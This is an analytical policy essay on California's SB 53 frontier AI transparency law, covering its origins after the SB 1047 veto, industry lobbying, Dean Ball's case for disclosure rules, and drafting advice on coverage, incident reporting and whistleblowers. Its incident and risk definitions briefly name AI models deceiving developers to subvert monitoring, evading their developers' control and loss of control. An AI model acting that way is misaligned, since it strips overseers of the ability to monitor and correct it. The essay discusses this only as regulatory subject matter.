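# California's SB 53 as a Model for Light-Touch Frontier AI Transparency Law

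## How SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill by the same author, San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

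A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write software, answer scientific questions and hold a conversation. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually rely on the amount of computation used in training, since more computation has generally produced more capable models. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, notes that a developer can estimate this figure before training starts and that whoever runs the computers can check it. But it also notes that better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, and that the figure doesn't measure how widely people use a model or for what. The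 report therefore recommends using computation as a first filter, never on its own.

SB 53 places its heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days. It also may not punish employees who handle catastrophic risk for raising concerns. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. The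 law does not set a safety standard that models must meet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its September analysis of the bill, called this "a very light-touch approach".

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have regulated the development of AI models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down before training began. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Outside auditors would have checked compliance under standards from a new state Board of Frontier Models. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer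 meant to train a covered model.

SB 1047 would also have penalized developers whose models caused death, injury or property damage. According to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offense. The Attorney General could also have sued for damages, including punitive damages. Venture capital firms and trade groups fought these liability provisions hardest, arguing that they would stifle small companies.

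Newsom gave other reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role. But he argued that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. He did not object in the message to audits or shutdown switches as such, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable".

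Newsom's veto message may not have given all of his reasons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributed the veto to industry lobbying and pressure from the national Democratic leadership. The Center's political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, so the newsletter is not a neutral source, but its account fits SB 53 better than the veto message does. SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticized and dropped the obligations that companies had criticized.

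### The working group's report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to study how California should proceed. Their group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy called for a "trust but verify" approach. It argued that policy should draw on developers' expertise, because they know the most about their models, but that others must be able to check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues based this argument partly on history. Tobacco companies suppressed research into the harm their products did, and oil companies' internal documents recorded climate risks that the public heard about much later. The report said explicitly that it was not accusing AI companies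 of the same motives. As evidence of current disclosure practices, it cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers scored on average 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use.

They drew four recommendations from this. Developers should publish information about their safety practices, security practices, and pre-release testing. Independent researchers should be able to test models without fear of a ban or a lawsuit. Whistleblower protections should cover more than reports of lawbreaking, because releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous but legal. Developers should report serious incidents to the government, under a definition kept narrow at first so that trivial reports do not obscure important ones.

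The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and that much of it came from AI companies. Anthropic, for instance, had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would otherwise help people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The report says little about liability beyond mentioning that verified disclosure might reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits and that insurance could shift incentives. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, noted this gap and the irony that the recommendations otherwise largely resembled what Newsom had just vetoed. That overstates the resemblance, because the report does not propose a ban on releasing risky models or a duty to be able to shut them down. But its near-silence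 on liability helped Wiener, who could now write a bill without the most contested part of SB 1047 and present it as the advice of the governor's own experts.

### From whistleblower bill to transparency bill

SB 53 was narrower when Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025. It had two main elements, both from SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed that version 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill did not yet contain the disclosure provisions, so the unanimous vote does not show support for mandatory disclosure.

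On 9 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, the senator announced amendments in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. They required the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report critical incidents. He presented the amendments as making voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding. He also had a new political argument, since the US Senate had just voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a federal budget bill.

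At its hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added annual independent audits and a revenue threshold of $100 million to the bill. The audits would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to form. Amendments at the end of August and on 5 September removed the audits, which were the main form of independent verification. They also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, among many other changes. Transformer judged that enforcement was now "more 'trust' than 'verify'", because a breach would probably come to light only if an insider spoke up.

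### Supporters, opponents and their arguments

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Unions, the University of California and many AI safety organizations also supported it. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the sponsors argued that companies had no duty to tell the public how they were managing risks they themselves called serious, or to report when something went wrong.

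Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, the first large AI company to do so. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would prefer federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In its letter to the legislature, it also argued that without a legal floor, companies with ever stronger models would be increasingly tempted to cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with competitors. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also suits Anthropic, which was already publishing most of what the law would require and would see its rivals held to the same practice.

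OpenAI wanted a different route. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, wrote to Newsom about how state rules should fit with those of other governments. His proposal was that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. In an accompanying post OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" and counted some 1,000 bills in state legislatures that year. (By August 2026 the company was asking California for more regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.)

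Meta welcomed the bill with reservations, while also setting up a California super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections. A second super PAC, backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, started at about the same time. The publication Transformer described both as efforts to discourage AI regulation.

OpenAI and the trade groups both complained of a regulatory patchwork. Anthropic's answer was that a national standard would be better, but there was none. The policy researcher Miles Brundage called OpenAI's appeal to federal leadership disingenuous when the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. Supporters also pointed out that the European code obliges companies to write safety frameworks and model documentation but not to publish them in full, so a company relying on the exemption Lehane proposed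 could have kept from the public much of what SB 53 was meant to disclose. The bill did make one concession to concerns about overlapping rules, by letting OES accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's.

Industry groups complained about the paperwork the bill would require. In a letter about an earlier draft, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected to detailed planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario", much of it speculative. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote jointly about the September text, saying they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a clerical error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The sponsors replied that the bill set no technical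 standards and only required companies to describe their own approach, which was minimal compared with what the large developers were already doing voluntarily. I think the sponsors had the stronger argument about burden, at least for the few companies in scope. Their answer on the lack of a correction period was weaker, beyond the fact that the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

The third worry was trade secrets. The Chamber of Progress argued that even describing what a company had redacted, and why, could expose its strategy. The joint letter said criminals and foreign governments could target the summaries of internal risk assessments that large frontier developers must send to OES, normally every three months. Supporters could point out that SB 53 lets developers redact whatever they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and requires them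 to explain a redaction only as far as those same concerns allow. It also exempts the summaries from public records requests and requires OES to restrict them to staff who need to see them. These provisions can't ensure that a state emergency agency will keep the files safe in practice.

The trade groups' strongest objection, which got less attention, was that a revenue threshold exempts a small company with a dangerous model from the heavier duties. Their joint letter quoted the working group's own warning against such thresholds, which cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anthropic answered that small companies are less likely to build such models and should not carry the cost. The legislature partly conceded the objection. In the enacted text's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it acknowledged that smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risk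 in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### The votes and the signature

According to LegiScan, the Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day. The bill had drawn no opposing votes in May. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently left the White House, had estimated about a 75% chance that the bill would be signed by the end of the month.

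Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. In the announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he said the state could protect its communities while the industry kept growing, and that "this legislation strikes that balance". His office also justified the bill by saying that it followed the working group's recommendations and filled a gap left by the federal government's failure to pass comprehensive AI policy. In his signing message, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he presented the law as a model for other places.

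Newsom did not repeat his earlier objection that a law aimed only at the largest models creates a false sense of security, although that objection applies to SB 53 at least as well as to SB 1047. The working group's three leaders worded their statement in the governor's announcement with some care, saying that the act "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify".

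## Dean Ball's case for requiring disclosure

Dean Ball, one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, thought SB 53 was worth passing. He is an AI policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He spent five months of 2025 in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. He then became a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI, which SB 53 regulates, but he had published his main assessments of the law before then.

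### The argument

Ball put the case most compactly in *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 newsletter that proposed a federal law. It runs as follows:

1. Real-world evidence shows that frontier models can give meaningful help with cyberattacks and with synthetic biology, which includes the engineering of dangerous organisms.
2. Nobody knows how, when or how far these risks will materialize, but they are large enough to justify modest action now.
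3. Government rules prescribing how developers should reduce the risks would probably cause more problems than they solved.
4. Developers should therefore have to assess and reduce the risks themselves, and tell the public how they are doing it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Ball defended at greater length in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* in February 2026. He doubted that officials could design safety standards better than what developers already do, and thought they would quite likely make things worse. He also expected advanced AI to change both what standards could achieve and what people would want from them, so rules written now would become outdated.

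Ball's best examples of bad drafting come from other kinds of AI law. An Illinois statute forbids offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve someone's mental health. Ball asked how a chatbot company could comply when a user says he is lonely and wants cheering up. But in the same newsletter he called SB 53 technically sophisticated. His evidence shows that legislatures often write bad technical rules, which is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a competent drafter couldn't write a good one.

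The third premise also doesn't establish the conclusion, because prescriptive rules could do harm without published safety plans doing any good. Ball supplied the missing step in earlier work with two co-authors, arguing that the public and legislators know too little about frontier AI to decide what to regulate, and that disclosure would help them find out. He also relied on the courts to compensate people harmed by AI. Disclosure could help the courts too, since published safety policies, as Transformer pointed out, give judges and juries a record of what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

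### How Ball's view developed

In April 2024 Ball attacked SB 1047 in an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. He objected that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. He argued that nobody can guarantee this for a general-purpose tool, and that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak might never have founded Apple if they had needed to promise that no one would use their computers for serious crimes. He also feared that the bill would make it nearly impossible to release frontier models openly. The email addressed an early version of the bill, which legislators later softened, and did not propose disclosure as an alternative.

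Ball also mocked the bill for regulating models that commit crimes on their own or escape from data centers, which he called "the stuff of science fiction". Eighteen months later, the catastrophic risks listed in his own draft statute included a model evading its developer's control and a model committing what would be a serious crime if a human did it. By then he took the danger much more seriously, but he still opposed making developers guarantee safety.

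About two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed with him about the bill. They wanted companies to announce when a model first reached a major new capability, if necessary anonymously through a federal agency. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and their reasons for believing that a model would not cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve those reasons. Fourth, they proposed whistleblower protections, starting from those in SB 1047, which they thought "reasonably close to the ideal". SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires companies to publish something similar to the proposed safety reasoning, but it does not require them to publish the principles they train models to follow or announce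 new capabilities before release.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which Ball wrote with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House, argued that a law should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI had released o1, a model that does better the longer it computes before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold for computation used in training. That computation is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether to include failed training runs or the work of generating artificial training data. Some dangers, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or sabotage by an employee, also have little to do with any one model.

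Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that defining coverage by dangerous capabilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them. They suggested covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They admitted that they had no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, a version of the trade groups' DeepSeek objection. They also called transparency only the minimum that such a law might require. Because they might disagree about anything stricter, they left open options up to the kind of oversight that nuclear plants face.

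Ball gave his fullest judgment of SB 53 in *What's up with the States?* on 21 August 2025. At that point, the bill still required annual outside audits from 2030 and required incident reports to go to the Attorney General. He liked that it focused on large companies and let each developer choose its own technical methods, with no official reviewing or approving the result. He also thought the United States could press other governments to adopt it as a lighter American standard in place of the European Union's code of practice.

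His reservations were substantial:

- The bill concentrated on catastrophic risks that are not the main AI harms people experience today.
- Later legislatures could easily turn a duty to describe safety practices into a duty to adopt particular ones.
- The definition of a critical safety incident could produce a flood of reports, because it covered any deception of developers by a model outside a test. Ball suggested limiting it to deception that poses a material risk, and the enacted law has a limit of that kind.
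- Audits could turn safety plans into box-ticking exercises.
- The bill assumed that frontier developers make purely digital systems, although by 2030 they might be making robots.

Ball wrote that he did not entirely see whom the bill would help. Still, he found the risks believable, thought that managing them was a proper task for government, and called the drafters' restraint "worthy of applause".

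By the time Ball spoke to Transformer in early September, legislators had removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold. He said that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would not make the average American trust AI companies more, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". He supported the bill but was never enthusiastic about it, and citing him in favor of a similar law without saying so would overstate his support.

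### Ball's draft federal law

Ball turned the argument into a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which he published with *Be It Enacted*. He said its safety disclosure requirement built on SB 53, but the two differ a good deal.

| | SB 53 | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months |
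| Express duty to follow the framework | Yes | No |
| Report with each new frontier model | Yes | No |
| Published model specification | No | Yes, for widely used products and models made for children |
| Incident reports to the government | Yes, normally within 15 days | No, but the framework must state what the developer commits to report |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Enforcement | California Attorney General | Federal Trade Commission |

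A model specification explains how a developer intends its model to behave, including which instructions take priority and what the model must never do. Ball would require one, with an annex on protecting minors, from companies that have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and whose products minors might foreseeably use. The requirement addresses a weakness he had seen in SB 53, since parents are more likely to care how a chatbot treats their children than how its developer tests for biological risk.

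Ball's threshold is based on spending rather than revenue. It is meant to cover companies like Safe Superintelligence, his example, which spends heavily on research but intends to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. SB 53 would not require such a company to publish a framework as long as it had little revenue.

The draft's lack of whistleblower protections is harder to defend. Ball and Kokotajlo had called such protections essential for holding companies to their own commitments, and they matter more in the draft than in SB 53 because the draft requires neither audits nor incident reports. It also does not expressly require a developer to follow its own framework. The Federal Trade Commission could probably treat a broken promise as deceptive under its ordinary powers, but only if it learned of the breach.

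Other parts of the draft are surprisingly demanding. A framework would have to include criteria for halting training or release, name the people responsible, and explain whether the developer could quickly shut a model down and whom it would notify in an incident. In August, Ball had called very similar language about shutdowns and notification in SB 53 "rather prescriptive". But the draft gives developers 30 days to correct technical defects, which addresses the trade groups' complaint that SB 53 punishes clerical errors.

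Ball relied on the common law to compensate people harmed by AI. These are the rules that courts have built up through their decisions, including the duty to take reasonable care. The draft leaves the common law in place and would have courts consider how a developer distributed its model and who controlled the system when it did harm. In return for the disclosure duties, it would stop states for three years from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning pricing algorithms, discrimination, mental health or disclosure. The disclosure category includes safety assessments, so the draft would probably have suspended much of SB 53. Ball argued for a national disclosure rule and accepted state laws like California's as second best.

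### Objections to relying on disclosure

*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 article from Stanford Law School, challenges the premise of SB 53, arguing that disclosure works only alongside performance standards and serious enforcement. SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe any tests or stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests. A developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The article points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity.

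Ball replied to this kind of criticism in February 2026. He argued that nobody yet knows the best standards and that engineers are more likely than officials to work them out, so the law's lack of prescription is as much a strength as a limitation. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar defense in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, arguing that developers can experiment while their reports give legislators the evidence to write better rules later. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also presents the law as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence, although Singer was a lead author of the report on which California based the law.

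Ball's argument is convincing on why a legislature should not write detailed standards now, but less so on what protects people in the meantime. His main safeguard against a weak plan is the threat of a lawsuit, but a court can award damages only after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than a company can pay. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also points out that if disclosure revealed an imminent catastrophe, the government would need legal authority to act on the warning. Ball's draft does not provide that authority.

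Other critics think that even requiring disclosure goes too far. In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, a column for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2025) reported that AI companies saw SB 53 as the start of a slippery slope. OpenAI compared it to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which began as a simple duty to consider environmental harm and ended up tying up construction projects in litigation. The comparison is weaker than it looks because private parties bring many of the environmental lawsuits, whereas only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53's disclosure duties. The Stanford article considers this limit a defect, but it also keeps SB 53 from leading to litigation the way the environmental law did.

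Ball shared the worry about the slope and wanted a federal law to restrain the states. In *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (January 2026), he complained that state legislators were now calling all sorts of burdensome bills "transparency" measures. One New York bill would require every generative AI developer, including small and open projects, to list the web address of every source of its training data. A disclosure law is light only if it covers few companies and requires information they can reasonably produce.

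The remaining objection is that SB 53 changes little, because most frontier developers already published safety plans. Ball used the same fact to show that the burden was small, which partly supports the objection, since the less a law burdens companies, the less it is likely to change what they do. He answered that companies had been disclosing voluntarily and on their own terms. OpenAI's safety policy did not change when SB 53 took effect, he noted, but OpenAI now had a legal duty to follow it. That is a real gain, because a company under competitive pressure can no longer quietly drop its commitments. Legislatures may also be unwilling to pass much more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills mirroring industry practice had become law while the most demanding ones had failed.

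### Ball's views in 2026

Ball's position changed most on independent verification. In August 2025 he had listed the audit requirement among SB 53's faults. By February 2026, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he thought the law's more important limitation was that it provided no way to check whether companies follow their plans. He compared this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors, where few investors would trust the figures.

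A public dispute over whether OpenAI had broken SB 53 with a new model partly prompted this. No trusted body could settle the dispute, and Ball took no side because he was advising an organization that was writing a report on the law. He still thought legislators had probably been right to drop the audit clauses, which left open who would qualify as an auditor and who would pay. But he expected the time for verification to come within a year or two. He wanted private experts to do the verification under federal oversight, perhaps as a condition of a developer's insurance. He disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to an institute working on AI verification and held a small stake in an AI insurance startup. Without waiting for a federal scheme, the governor of Illinois signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires annual audits, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show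 Your Work* (2026).

Ball started at OpenAI on the same day as head of Strategic Futures, a new team that works on legislative proposals and the company's internal governance. He announced the move in *That Untravell'd World*, where he promised that OpenAI would not approve or edit his newsletter, though he might be unable to discuss lawsuits or confidential plans. His earlier arguments can still be judged on their merits, but what he now writes about frontier regulation is the view of someone with a direct interest in it.

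In his first post for the company's new blog, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Ball wrote that the gravest long-term danger is that AI will let a few people hold power without needing everyone else's cooperation. He thinks a "small but serious category of risks" still calls for collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible. The post does not mention SB 53.

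## Drafting a law on this model: coverage, disclosure, incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Several of SB 53's weaknesses come from single clauses that another state persuaded by Ball's argument could easily change. Drafters there should start from the chaptered text, the version that became law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces. Some summaries still mention a $10 million penalty or audits from 2030, which appeared only in earlier drafts.

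### Coverage

SB 53 applies to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations covers the original training and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold, so some duties begin before the model is finished. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, a threshold that legislators raised from $100 million.

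The European Union's AI Act starts from a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations, and lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as how many businesses use a model. California's rule is simpler to apply but harder to adapt. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General redefine by regulation which developers are covered, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the enacted law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, every year from January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thought that might be enough in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. It warned that Congress could take years to update the definitions, so a federal version of the law would need to let an agency adjust them.

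The trade groups' complaint that a revenue threshold misses small companies with dangerous models still stands. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the final vote, made the opposite complaint, that the threshold is too broad, because the $500 million includes revenue unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, have sales above that level, and any that trained their own frontier model would take on the full set of duties. But *More on SB 53* conceded that such companies will almost certainly license a model instead, and that exempting small firms keeps compliance costs from protecting the incumbents.

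The rules are less clear when one company modifies another's model. *Out of Control* read the bill as placing no duties on a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. A reader replied that the definition counts the computing used in the original training run without specifying who must have done the training. On that reading, a large retailer that lightly fine-tuned a freely available frontier model could become a large frontier developer. The legislature probably did not intend this, but a law modeled on SB 53 should rule it out explicitly.

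The newsletter and the trade groups also worried that the original developer might have to publish a new report whenever someone else modified its model. The enacted wording makes that unlikely, because the duty arises when a frontier developer itself deploys a model. Drafters could settle the point by adding one sentence.

The law is also limited to catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

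- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

In September, legislators added exclusions to the definition for risks from information already publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful federal government activity, and falls in share value. The definition's clause on cyberattacks is narrow. If a criminal gang used a model to plan and run a devastating cyberattack but directed the work itself, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition because humans were overseeing it. A legislature worried about AI-assisted hacking would have to widen that clause.

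### Disclosure

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting and testing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- reducing the risks it finds
- reviewing its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively itself
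- bringing in third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out
- managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model getting around oversight

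The developer must also comply with what it has published. But ARI pointed out that the law only requires a developer to describe its approach, so a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. Ball answered that officials do not know enough to define adequate safeguards.

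Even a legislature that agrees with Ball could make commitments harder to drop. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with its reasons. A company could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and tell the public a month later. Requiring publication before the change takes effect would remove that delay without prescribing any safety method.

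Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only include basic information unrelated to safety: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Both can put this information in the model card or system card that developers commonly publish with a release.

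Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with the law. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 does not expressly entitle anyone to read it. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Adding that power would let an official check whether a redaction was justified without exposing the secret. The trade groups instead wanted the law changed so that developers would never have to disclose confidential information or explain why they withheld it.

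Large frontier developers regularly send OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries contain the most sensitive information, and only OES receives them. An earlier draft would have made internal-use assessments public. The committee considered these assessments particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before release, when no transparency report yet exists. The trade groups called quarterly summaries unnecessary, although the law lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. The law does not require OES to review the summaries or act on them, so a law modeled on it should at least assign someone qualified to read them.

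### Verification

SB 53 does not require a developer to let anyone check its work, since it omits the annual audits that the July 2025 draft would have required. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the transparency report must state how far they were involved, but a developer could lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

The working group had itself written that "transparency alone is insufficient", but the best argument for dropping the audits was that nobody yet knew who would qualify as an auditor.

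On 9 September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the registry must exist by 1 January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may perform the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

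In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage from training to deployment, along with baseline safety standards set by the state. The governor's office announced the proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A state copying SB 53 now has less reason to leave out audits, and it could set their start date a few years away, as the July draft did.

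### Incident reports

SB 53 has a closed list of four critical safety incidents.

| Critical safety incident | Must someone have died or been injured? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them | Yes |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No, property damage above $1 billion is enough |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes |
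| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

A frontier developer of any size must report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's legislature originally chose 72 hours for all incidents. The trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days, but the initial report needs only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, and the developer can amend it later.

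Members of the public can also report incidents, although OES need not review those reports. From January 2027, OES must send the legislature and governor an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If a developer chooses to follow a federal reporting rule that OES has accepted in place of the state's, breaking that rule violates SB 53.

The September amendments narrowed the list of reportable incidents to exclude some events that had not yet hurt anyone. As a result, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until someone was injured. Nor would a developer have to report that its model broke into outside computers, if the model caused no injury or catastrophic damage and did not deceive the developer.

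Ball and the working group both worried about a flood of trivial reports. That concern justifies the limit on the deception category but not the injury requirement for stolen weights, since such thefts should be rare and any government would want to know about one immediately. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that California will need to ensure that developers report enough information on serious incidents. The state's November recommendations also call for wider reporting. The simplest improvement for a new law would be to delete the injury requirement for stolen weights.

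### Whistleblowers

SB 53's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's disclosure and reporting rules. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report and must make it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. These provisions do not protect an employee who reports to a journalist.

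SB 53 protects qualifying employees who report a danger before any harm occurs, and they need reasonable cause rather than proof. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, described narrower protection in December 2025. It reported that the law protects employees only after death or injury has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe, and quoted Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy as saying that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". But in the whistleblower chapter, the list of critical safety incidents only helps define which employees qualify.

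Employees may also report a violation without showing any danger. Since a large frontier developer violates the act by ignoring its own framework, the act protects an employee who reveals that the company skipped a promised safety test. The working group had wanted to protect reports of this kind of breach.

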